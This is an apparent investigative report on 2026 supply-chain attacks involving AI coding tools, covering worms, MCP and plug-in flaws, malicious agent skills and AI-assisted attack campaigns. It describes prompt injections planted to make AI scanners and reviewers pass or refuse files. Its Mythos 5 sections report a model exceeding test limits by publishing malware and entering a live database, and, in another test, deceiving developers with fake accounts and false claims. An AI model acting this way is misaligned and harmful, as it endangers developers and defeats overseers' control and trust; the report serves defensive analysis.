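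Hades also made cleaning up dangerous. It installed a program that checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked and deleted the user's home directory if it didn't. Revoking a stolen token is normally one of the first things a victim should do, but Fogel advises disconnecting the computer from the network and removing the malware first.

The malware also contained text aimed at the AI tools that some security teams use to inspect suspicious code. One comment was written to persuade the model that the file was clean. In another sample, Tenable found requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which were meant to make a model refuse to read the file. A scanner that treated the refusal as a lack of findings would let the malware through, so Tenable recommends treating refusals as a warning sign.

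Fogel found that the attacker had also set the author name on one commit to "claude" by hand, which made an AI agent appear to have written it. Git lets anyone enter any author name, and the commit had no signature to confirm it.

### How many repositories did the worms infect?

The published figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 323 | npm packages with malicious versions on May 19 | Carlsen-Phelan |
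| 5 | Repositories of one maintainer that received the same commit within 49 seconds | Fogel |
| 121 | Repositories affected by Miasma | SafeDep |
| 73 | Microsoft repositories that GitHub disabled on June 5 | Kurmi |
| About 37 | Malicious PyPI releases in the Hades campaign | Fogel |
| About 88 | Encrypted sets of stolen credentials found in two GitHub accounts | Fogel |

Kurmi's analysis for StepSecurity documents one malicious commit in one Microsoft repository, Azure/durabletask. Several hours later, GitHub disabled that repository and 72 others. The total is often misreported as the number of repositories the attack hit. The Hacker News (2026) says that attackers compromised 73 of Microsoft's open-source projects, and Fogel says that the worm "reached" 73 repositories, but Kurmi's analysis is closer to the evidence.

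OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists all 73 repositories and when they went offline. GitHub disabled them within 105 seconds, which suggests an automated process. The list includes Windows driver documentation and many repositories for Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for running code in the cloud. OpenSourceMalware concludes that GitHub chose the repositories by ownership rather than by checking each one for infection.

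Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and had restored some of them after review. It said it had also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded content from the affected repositories. It did not say how many repositories contained malware. The evidence supports a count of 73 repositories taken offline and at least one infected.

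The attacker disguised the commit in durabletask by dating it to March 2020, describing it as a routine code change and adding a label that stopped the build pipeline from running. But the commit changed no source code and only added five files. Kurmi says the attacker used the same contributor account as in a May attack on the durabletask package. Microsoft had apparently not cut off all of the attacker's access in the two and a half weeks between the attacks.

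One of the repositories disabled in the shutdown held an action that other projects used to deploy software to Azure, and their workflows failed when it disappeared.

None of these figures shows how many developers' assistants ran a planted file. The 88 sets of stolen credentials are the most direct evidence of theft, and Fogel treats 88 as a minimum because both accounts went offline during the investigation. But the worm also ran when someone installed an infected package, so some or all of the victims may have had no AI assistant.

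### The Amazon Q flaw

Tool definitions have the same weakness as session hooks. In June 2026, Wiz disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-12957) in Amazon Q's VS Code extension. The extension read a list of MCP servers from the open project and started them without asking the user. A listed "server" could be any command the attacker chose, and it inherited the developer's environment variables, including any cloud credentials in them. The Hacker News (2026) gives the severity as 8.5 out of 10.

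According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories*, an attacker could get a developer to open such a project by sending it as a coding test for a fake job, publishing it as a package with a misspelled name, or proposing a malicious change to a popular project.

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* says that a developer only had to open the malicious repository, while AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says that the user also had to trust the workspace when prompted. AWS is more precise about the steps, but VS Code's prompt asks whether the user trusts whoever wrote the files in the folder, so a user who answered yes had not agreed to start any particular MCP server.

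Wiz reported the flaw on April 20, and AWS released a fix on May 12, in version 1.65.0 of the component that runs Amazon Q inside editors. Most users received it automatically. Before it loads a project's MCP servers, Amazon Q now asks for consent and lets the user review the commands, according to Wiz's text as reproduced by ThreatCluster.

### What the trust prompts tell users

In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI compared four command-line assistants and found that all of them started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* concentrates on Claude Code, whose prompt had become less informative. It used to warn about a project's MCP servers and let the user decline them, but Anthropic removed this warning in version 2.1. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes the other three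 prompts:

| Assistant | What the prompt tells the user about the project's MCP servers |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (May 2026) | No specific warning, only a general "quick safety check" about the project |
| Gemini CLI (May 2026) | Lists the servers by name |
| Cursor CLI (May 2026) | Mentions MCP in general terms |
| Copilot CLI (May 2026) | Does not mention MCP |
| Amazon Q (after the fix) | Asks separately before loading the servers, and lets the user review them |

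All four assistants that Adversa AI tested made trusting the folder the default answer, so a user could accept by pressing one key. Until the user trusts a folder, VS Code opens it in its own restricted mode, which does not run automatic tasks.

When Claude Code runs in a build pipeline through Anthropic's GitHub action, the trust prompt never appears. Help Net Security warns that the assistant could then load a malicious project file from an outsider's pull request, as in the GitInject attacks. Fogel considers pipelines the worst place for these attacks, because the malware can run unattended and steal the pipeline's secrets.

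### Is trusting a folder the user's decision?

Anthropic's security team reviewed Adversa AI's report and decided that the behaviour was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is supposed to resist. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's position is that a user who chooses to trust a folder consents to everything in the project's configuration.

A good argument for this is that developers normally open a project to build and test it, and both run the project's code. A malicious author who couldn't use a session hook could put the same command in the tests, as the Miasma attacker also did. More prompts might not help either, since people stop reading them when they see too many.

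One reply is that users can't meaningfully consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. A developer might open an unfamiliar project just to read it, or to ask the assistant whether it is safe, with no plan to run its code. A general question about trust leaves out the fact that matters most to that developer, which is that saying yes may immediately start a program. Gemini CLI's list of servers shows that a prompt can include at least some of this information.

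Fogel makes a different objection, based on how the worms spread. Developers routinely trust their own company's repositories, and they are usually right to trust the people who write them. But a worm with a colleague's stolen token can add a file that none of those people wrote, so a project can be dangerous even when the user is right to trust its developers.

A one-time prompt also doesn't cover later changes. Mini Shai-Hulud added hooks to projects already on the developer's disk, many of which the developer had probably trusted long before. To protect against this, an assistant would have to ask again whenever a hook or tool definition changed.

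AWS treated a similar problem as a vulnerability, even though the user had to trust the workspace first, and added a separate prompt. Its fix shows that asking a more specific question is practical, although the benefit would be limited if developers accepted the new prompt as automatically as the old one. It doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because companies can reasonably set different limits on what a product should protect against.

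### Plugin4Shell

Users can also extend an assistant with plug-ins, which they usually get from a marketplace. A marketplace can pin a plug-in to an exact commit, just as a workflow can pin an action, so that users receive only the reviewed version. In September 2026, researchers at Air Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that defeated this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

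The assistants requested the pinned version but did not check what they received. Git, the system that stores the code, allows a branch to have a name identical to a commit hash. When a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git uses the branch (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). The owner of a plug-in's repository could create a branch with the same name as the approved commit and put different code in it. The assistant would install the new code and report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different fault with the same result.

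The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. But the attacker needs control of the plug-in's repository, either as its owner or through a stolen account. A reliable pin should protect users when a repository they once had reason to trust becomes malicious.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) checked the vendors' responses on September 27:

| Assistant | Response by late September 2026 |
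|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

The fix is for the assistant to compare the commit it fetched with the one it requested and stop if they differ. Users had little way of knowing that they needed the update, because Anthropic did not mention the fix in its release notes, and none of the four vendors had published a security advisory by September 18. GitHub stated in its documentation that changes to branches could not affect a pinned plug-in, which the attack disproved.

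### Skills that turn malicious

A skill that contains only written instructions can do as much damage as ordinary malware. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill acts with the agent's own authority.

Attackers began publishing malicious skills in large numbers in early 2026 on ClawHub, a store for users of the OpenClaw agent. OpenSourceMalware found 28 from January 27 to 29, aimed at users of Claude Code and OpenClaw, then called Moltbot. Another 386 appeared over the next few days. The attackers disguised the skills as cryptocurrency trading tools and tried to persuade people to run commands that installed a data-stealing program. The security company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42.

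A campaign in July relied more on the agents. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, which soon appeared on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel. The copied skills were harmless at first, but on July 11, after they had begun to attract users, the attacker added malicious setup instructions.

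The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task, so a person who checked only that file would have found nothing wrong. The harmful text was in a separate setup document, which the agent was supposed to open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. That document told the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and presented this as part of the only supported way to install the tool. Some skills contained no malicious command but referred the agent to another skill that led to the document.

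In Zenity's tests, the downloaded program searched for login keys, cloud credentials, package-registry tokens and the settings of AI coding tools. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills remained available for about three weeks after they became malicious. Outside researchers were scanning new PyPI packages for harmful code, while the skills hid their harmful step in what looked like installation advice.

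Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies could remain on users' computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that, beyond this campaign, Zenity found dozens of skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, possibly for future attacks.

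### What do 1.7 million installs prove?

By the time Zenity found the Paperclip copies, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for them. Zenity says it does not know how many people were affected. The total combines installs of several skills, and one user can install a skill more than once. TechRadar's headline nonetheless presents the total as evidence of a growing number of victims.

The counts for the individual skills suggest that the total includes a lot of duplication. On July 11, the directory showed 7,800 installs for the most popular skill and 46,600 for all six, an average of almost 7,800 each. Counts this similar would be unlikely if people had chosen the skills separately. Most users probably installed the whole set at once, and the directory counted each skill separately. Later, several of the skills had counts near 300,000. If the same pattern held, 1.7 million installs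 would mean roughly 300,000 installations of the set.

Even that number would include repeat and automated installations. Some people also installed the skills before July 11, while the instructions were still clean, although most installations probably came after that date.

A user could install a malicious skill without running the malware. For most of July, an agent had to open the setup document and follow it, which it might never do if the user already had Paperclip or gave it other work. On July 30, the attacker added an install script to the copied project, but the script ran only if someone installed the project itself.

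The count is good evidence that the attacker reached a large audience and that the directory promoted the skills, which appeared on its trending list several times in July. It is weak evidence of how many credentials the attacker stole. Investigators would need records from the attacker's server or the victims' networks to determine that. Zenity advises users to search their network logs for connections to that server, and to treat a computer as compromised if the malicious program ran on it.

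## Are AI agents carrying out supply-chain attacks themselves?

AI agents carried out at least parts of several supply-chain attacks in 2026. In February, a GitHub account that called itself an autonomous research agent attacked public projects and took over the repository of the security scanner Trivy, although a person was probably directing it. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI without a person directing it, during a test that was supposed to have no internet access.

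An AI can write the malicious code, find projects to attack, or carry out the attack and decide what to do next. Evidence that it did one of these is not evidence that it did the others.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw appeared on February 20, 2026, and described itself as running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for StepSecurity, describes its attacks on seven repositories. They had three kinds of weakness:

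- **Privileged jobs that ran outsiders' code.** This is the mistake behind the pwn request, and the attacker found it at Trivy, at Akri and at awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go language.
- **Workflows that pasted outsiders' text into a command.** Nx had this flaw with pull request titles. At Microsoft and RustPython the text was the name of a branch, and at Datadog it was the name of a file.
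- **An AI reviewer that took its instructions from the proposed change.** The attacker found this at a project called ambient-code.

| Repository | Result |
|---|---|
| aquasecurity/trivy | Code ran, and the attacker took over the repository |
| avelino/awesome-go | Code ran, and the attacker stole a repository token |
| project-akri/akri | Code ran |
| DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | Code ran, and the attacker added a harmless commit on a new branch |
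| microsoft/ai-discovery-agent | Code probably ran |
| RustPython/RustPython | The injected command started but failed |
| ambient-code/platform | The AI reviewer refused |

Published counts of successful attacks differ mainly in how they treat the uncertain cases. Sharma's article variously gives the total as at least four repositories, five of seven, and at least six. Four cases are confirmed, adding Microsoft makes five, and adding RustPython makes six. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also reports five of seven, but names RustPython as one of the five. Cohen covers only six targets, leaving out RustPython. Wiz later wrote of seven successful attacks, which cannot be right because the attack on ambient-code failed.

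The account was also active outside these seven repositories. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, is a report from Datadog, one of the victims. They recovered the attacker's activity log and found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories.

Their article also gives the best evidence of what a successful attack achieved. The attacker's second pull request worked, and a commit appeared in Datadog's repository 20 minutes after the first attempt. Datadog's automated review flagged the first pull request within a minute, but the workflow had already run the attacker's command, which failed. Datadog merged a fix 11 hours later. Company-wide rules stopped the attacker from changing the main branch or any release tag, and the job held no critical secrets.

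### The takeover of Trivy

Trivy had much weaker limits. One step in the vulnerable workflow loaded a component from the contributor's copy of the project, so the attacker could replace that component. According to Cohen, the workflow nevertheless contained a comment that it never executed code from pull requests. The job also had a token with broad permissions across Aqua Security's GitHub organisation.

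The attacker's code ran at 3:28 a.m. UTC on February 28. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the stolen token to post a message on the project's front page, boasting that they had found and revoked the token. The attacker also made the repository private, replaced it with an empty one and deleted every release from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. Cohen counts 97 deleted releases and InfoQ counts 178, and neither explains the difference.

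According to Cohen, the whole takeover took under 45 minutes, including the release of the malicious Trivy extension. Aqua Security discovered it around March 1, restored the repository and published a clean version. The company said people who had installed Trivy from a package manager or as a container image should not be affected.

The account claimed to be doing security research, and the front-page message said users were safe. But deleting years of releases and publishing an extension designed to steal credentials went far beyond demonstrating a flaw.

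### How autonomous was hackerbot-claw?

Sharma calls the attacker an autonomous bot and, in a later article, describes the campaign as fully autonomous. Cohen investigated the question in more detail and concluded that the attacker was "a human operator using an LLM as an execution layer". In Cohen's view, the person chose the targets and general methods, and the model wrote the attacks, opened the pull requests and revised them.

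The speed of the campaign shows that much of it was automated. In one case, the account copied a repository and uploaded a change 11 seconds later, though an ordinary script could do that with a change prepared in advance. The attacker also adapted the attacks to several differently built workflows in a few days, which is better evidence of a language model, but a skilled person could have done this too. The only evidence that the model was Claude Opus 4.5 is the account's own description.

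Cohen's evidence for a human operator comes mostly from the account's profile page, where a workflow published the results of the attacks. Ten of the workflow's 69 runs were started manually, in four sessions at similar times of day. Shortly after the Trivy theft, the account reduced its updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours, apparently to attract less attention.

The manual starts do not prove that a person was directing the agent, because a program can trigger the same kind of run through GitHub's API, as the Nx attacker did. The working hours and the choice of prominent targets still make human direction likely. Nobody has published the agent's logs or instructions, which could settle the question.

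### The failed attack on a Claude reviewer

The ambient-code project used Claude to review pull requests, and its workflow had Claude read the proposed version of CLAUDE.md. The attacker replaced 109 lines of documentation in that file with instructions to alter the project's README, commit the change and post a fake approval.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the attack within 82 seconds and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions that looked like an ordinary review policy. Claude refused those too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

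The workflow also limited the reviewer to a few commands for reading pull requests and issues and posting comments, so it could not have changed the README even if it had obeyed. It could still have posted the fake approval, which might have misled a maintainer.

The attacker also opened two issues in another Datadog repository, where a Claude bot assigned issues to teams. Both contained text meant to override specific safeguards in the bot's prompt, so the writer, whether a person or an AI, had probably read the public workflow file. Claude ignored both attempts.

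Four refusals in four attempts do not show that such bots are safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. An automated attacker can easily make 100 attempts. Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that worked in the campaign, but Datadog's limits on its workflow also worked, and they did not depend on a model's judgement.

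### prt-scan

Less than two weeks after hackerbot-claw's last attack, another attacker began a larger and cruder campaign, called prt-scan after the names of its branches. The attacker looked for only one flaw, a workflow that used pull_request_target and ran outsiders' code.

Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces the campaign to March 11, 2026, three weeks before its public discovery. The attacker used six accounts in succession and opened well over 500 pull requests, more than 475 of them from the last account in 26 hours. SafeDep's *prt-scan* reports more than 256, but that count covers only the last account and seems to date from before the account stopped.

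Fewer than 10% of the attempts that Wiz analysed succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects, where they usually exposed only a temporary GitHub token. Well-known targets such as Sentry and NixOS blocked the attack, for example by requiring a maintainer's approval before running a newcomer's workflow. The attacker did steal some lasting credentials, including cloud keys, and compromised 106 versions of two npm packages with the same maintainer. Those versions were numbered as test builds, so ordinary updates would probably not have installed them.

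Wiz thinks the attacker used AI, because the later pull requests contained code adapted to each project's language and testing tools, while the earliest waves used cruder scripts. Wiz also cites the speed of the campaign, but this is weak evidence, since a script can easily open 18 pull requests an hour.

The attacker sometimes put a Rust build file in a Python project and repeatedly tried actions that the stolen tokens did not permit. Wiz concludes that the attacker had automation but little understanding of GitHub's permissions. If a model wrote the code, it let someone with limited skill attack hundreds of projects in several languages, but it did not prevent these mistakes.

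### North Korean attackers and generative AI

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (July 29, 2026, with one detail corrected in August) links four npm package compromises to one North Korean group, which security companies call Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff, among other names. The packages were typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week.

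AWS has medium confidence in the link, based on reused code, similar methods and the servers the malware contacted. It considers typo-crypto a small trial because few people downloaded it. For the other three packages, the group deceived a trusted maintainer to gain access. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes Amazon's security chief describing the motive as financial.

The same article's section on generative AI describes attackers in general. AWS says they can now produce thousands of lines of convincing code around a backdoor, along with documentation, a plausible project history and invented maintainers. They can also make every copy of the malware different, which defeats scanners that look for known patterns. AWS gives no example of the North Korean group doing any of this, and no figures for how often anyone does.

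In the same section, AWS also predicts that attackers will hide instructions in packages to make AI scanners classify the code as safe. The Hades worm had already included such text in June. The article is therefore good evidence about who compromised the four packages, but it does not show that AI helped the attackers.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can hack. In one test, built by the evaluation company Irregular, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic first described the incident in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

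The model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the company to install it. This resembles slopsquatting, except that the package name came from a document instead of a model's mistake.

PyPI requires an account with an email address, and the model spent most of the session trying to get one. It looked for a phone number to register with, and for money to buy it, before finding another way. It published the package after about 1,400 actions.

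Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The session ended while the model was preparing a second malicious package.

*Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, checked the story against PyPI's public records. Another researcher had identified the package as mlflow-ui, published on July 18. The records show that it was downloaded 19 times with Python's standard installer that day and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Anthropic says the package was available for roughly an hour. The two figures may cover different periods, since PyPI can quarantine a package before finally removing it.

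They also differ on who stopped it. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic systems, while the headline of Hakan's newspaper story credits a man from Vienna. Both could be right if a person's report triggered an automatic quarantine.

According to OSV's malware record, the mlflow-ui package collected passwords and keys from the computer's environment, then searched for databases it could reach and copied them. The harm was limited largely because its name was new and PyPI acted quickly. The real package that mlflow-ui resembled had about 778,000 downloads the same day.

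### Anthropic's explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed the incident mainly to the faulty test set-up. The model had written early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic initially took this reasoning at face value.

It revised that view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now also blames two faults in the model. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

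Several experiments support the change. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the session, one at a time and without context. Those copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from real systems after only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it was no less likely to go ahead. When told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, the model did not use the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

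A reminder to stay within the named targets worked 90% of the time when the model had just read it, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. These replays started partway through the session, so the model's earlier actions may have influenced the results. In a long unattended task, the model would also be continuing from its own earlier actions.

Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attack. But one of its new monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the attack because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

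METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate with access to Anthropic's staff and records, but had apparently not published its findings by early December. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) takes a narrower outside view, that the package was ordinary and succeeded because automated systems ran whatever they installed. StepSecurity sells protection against this, but the scanner's leaked credentials support the point.

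### A second attempt, in a British test

Mythos 5 also attempted a supply-chain attack in July, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing it. The model opened a malicious pull request on a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off the usual safeguards.

According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the model then tried to get the change accepted by endorsing its own work from fake accounts and emailing the developers under invented names. When a GitHub user spotted the malware, the model rewrote the code's history and claimed that the harmful part was an accident. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

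This behaviour was more deceptive than the PyPI upload, in which Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, although most of those were not supply-chain attacks of this kind.

### What has AI changed so far?

The cases differ in how much of the work an AI did:

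| Case | Writing the malicious code | Choosing the target | Carrying out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw | Probably AI | Probably a person | Probably AI, with a person supervising |
| prt-scan | Probably AI in the later waves | An automated search | Automated, but the model's part is unclear |
| axios, debug and chalk | AWS reports no use of AI | The North Korean group | The North Korean group |
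| Mythos 5 on PyPI | AI | People set a fictional target, and AI chose the route | AI |
| Mythos 5 in the AISI test | AI | AI | AI |

The two clearest examples of an AI acting alone come from tests in which people told the model to hack something and removed its safeguards. They show that a model can carry out such an attack, but not that criminals are already having models carry out entire attacks on their own.

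AI has not much changed the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit. Pwn requests, command injection and registering a package name that someone else expects to use were all familiar long before 2026. The main addition is prompt injection against AI reviewers, which failed in this campaign but had probably worked against Cline a month earlier.

AI agents have also increased the speed of attacks less than it seems, because attacks were already too fast for most maintainers to respond in time. Hackerbot-claw took over Trivy in under 45 minutes, but the Nx attacker, who is not known to have used an AI agent for the break-in, needed only seven minutes to steal a publishing token.

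AI agents have probably made the most difference to the number of projects an attacker can try. Prt-scan tried hundreds, with code written for each one, which a script without a model would have struggled to do. But it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten, while hackerbot-claw ran code in at least four of seven carefully chosen repositories.

Obstacles that protect a registry mainly by being tedious, such as account registration, are also likely to deter an agent less than a person. A human attacker might have given up on mlflow-ui after failing to get an email account, but Mythos 5 continued for more than a thousand actions.

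## Does AI-written code make build pipelines less safe?

The evidence so far does not show that AI-written code makes build pipelines less safe overall. In early 2025, coding agents chose dependency versions with known flaws somewhat more often than people did. Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the average rate in 2025, but by December they leaked no more than human commits. Apparently nobody has compared the security of agent-written and human-written workflows. The number of AI-written changes is growing quickly, and researchers disagree about whether human review is keeping up.

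Six of the main studies on these questions use the same dataset, AIDev, so their findings are not independent. The part they use contains 33,596 pull requests that five agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in popular public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. It also has a smaller sample of pull requests by people.

### Workflow and build files

Agents rarely edit build pipelines. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that 7,817 of 711,923 file changes by agents, or 1.1%, were to pipeline configurations. Maintainers merged 68% of the pull requests that contained such changes, compared with 72% of the others. Builds succeeded about equally often in both groups (75.6% and 74.9%).

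These figures show whether the pipelines work, but not whether they are secure. An unsafe workflow like the one at Nx can run without errors. Ghaleb also had no human-written changes for comparison.

Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, came closer to measuring safety. They ran a scanner on 945 build files before and after an agent changed them. The files were for Maven, Gradle, CMake and Make, which are tools that compile programs and often fetch their dependencies. Most files (824) had no problems either time. The agents introduced problems in 66 files and removed them from 31.

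The scanner found 364 new problems, most of which concerned maintenance. The most common was a dependency version written as a wildcard (97 cases), which lets the build accept new versions automatically. Such a build can pick up a malicious release as soon as an attacker publishes it. More direct security problems were rare. The agents added five hard-coded credentials and two insecure web addresses, and removed three credentials and two addresses. In one project, Copilot moved credentials from the build file to separate settings.

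This study also lacks a human comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. Unsafe pipelines were common before agents could write them. Datadog notes that GitHub had warned about the pull_request_target trigger more than four years before the Nx attack. Datadog also found that 38% of organisations have at least one exploitable workflow. That is a useful background rate, but it doesn't measure AI's effect, because Datadog did not separate the workflows by who wrote them.

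In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah (2026) used four language models to check 95 workflows from Java projects against GitHub's recommended practices. Only 28% of all checks passed, and only 4% of the checks on permissions. These numbers are rough because the models often disagreed. If public workflows are this poor, agents that learned from them may be repeating people's mistakes.

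### Secrets in code

A developer who leaves a secret, such as a password or access key, in public code gives attackers a way into the project or its pipeline. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew by 43%, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets than in 2024.

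Over the year, GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of the commits co-authored by Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all commits. The rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, then fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, about the same as for human commits. GitGuardian's web summary of the report includes the doubled rate but not the later fall.

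GitGuardian must have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently, because a yearly average of 3.2% cannot be higher than the peak month's 3.1%. It does not explain the difference.

The report links the improvement to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in late September. The new model may be part of the explanation, but the rate had already started falling after August. Claude Code also went from 22 public commits in January to 2.16 million in December, so the later figures cover a very different group of users. For much of the year, its commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, which gave each commit more chances to include a secret, but by December the sizes were similar.

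Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used AIDev to compare agents with people and found that the agents leaked less overall. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for text that looked like a credential:

| Author | Pull requests searched | Share with an apparent credential |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,225 | 2.2% |
| All five agents | 7,708 | 0.9% |
| Codex | 4,570 | 0.5% |
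| Cursor | 571 | 0.5% |
| Claude Code | 241 | 3.3% |

Codex wrote more than half of the agents' pull requests, so it largely determines their average. Claude Code's rate comes from about eight cases, so its true rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 6.4%, a range that includes the human rate. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

The two sources are therefore compatible. Both suggest that Claude Code had a higher leak rate in mid-2025, and Kraishan's results show that this was not true of coding agents in general.

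AI also increases leaks because programs that use AI services need keys for them, and those keys can leak no matter who writes the code. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked keys for AI services in 2025, up 81% from 2024. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers.

### Dependencies

The evidence against agents is strongest for dependency versions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026), whose main result Bagmar and Saraf cite, uses data from AIDev. The paper counts a version as vulnerable only if the flaw was published before the pull request was opened.

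| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a fixed version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

The difference in major upgrades suggests that agents chose older versions. The first number in a package's version changes with a major release, so a developer who needs a major upgrade to get a fix is probably using a version far out of date. A model that chooses versions from memory could easily make this mistake, because its training data stops at a certain date. However, when people made vulnerable choices, the flaws were more often critical (23%, compared with 12% for agents).

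Overall, the agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. Part of this gap may come from errors in the human sample. Singla and colleagues used all 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, checked the same sample and removed 1,044 pull requests because bots or AI agents had created them. They do not say what the bots did, but many projects use bots to replace vulnerable dependencies. If the sample included pull requests from such bots, their fixes were counted as human.

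There is little evidence that agents add more dependencies than people do. New packages made up 45% of the agents' dependency changes and, judging from the published totals, about 47% of people's. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a dependency, and that the agents specified a version in 75% of those cases. Neither study assessed whether the new packages were necessary.

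Agents can also reduce a project's dependencies, for example by replacing a small package with a few lines of their own code. An attacker then has one fewer package to hijack, but the project's maintainers have to find and fix any flaws in the new code themselves. Removals made up 29.5% of the agents' dependency changes, but Singla and colleagues did not record the reasons, and some of the removed packages may have been unused.

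### The volume of changes and human review

Agents now write a substantial share of open-source changes. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests across one million repositories in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025. GitHub has reported 17 million agent pull requests in one month, but sources disagree on which month. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) gives June 2026, while the podcast AI & I gives March.

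Review has probably become slower. Treude and Baltes quote the analytics company Faros AI, which studied 22,000 developers and compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests went in without review. Faros AI sells tools that measure this, and other changes between the two periods could explain some of the difference. Some teams also now review code in conversations with an agent, which leaves no record on the pull request, so those changes would look unreviewed even if somebody had read them carefully.

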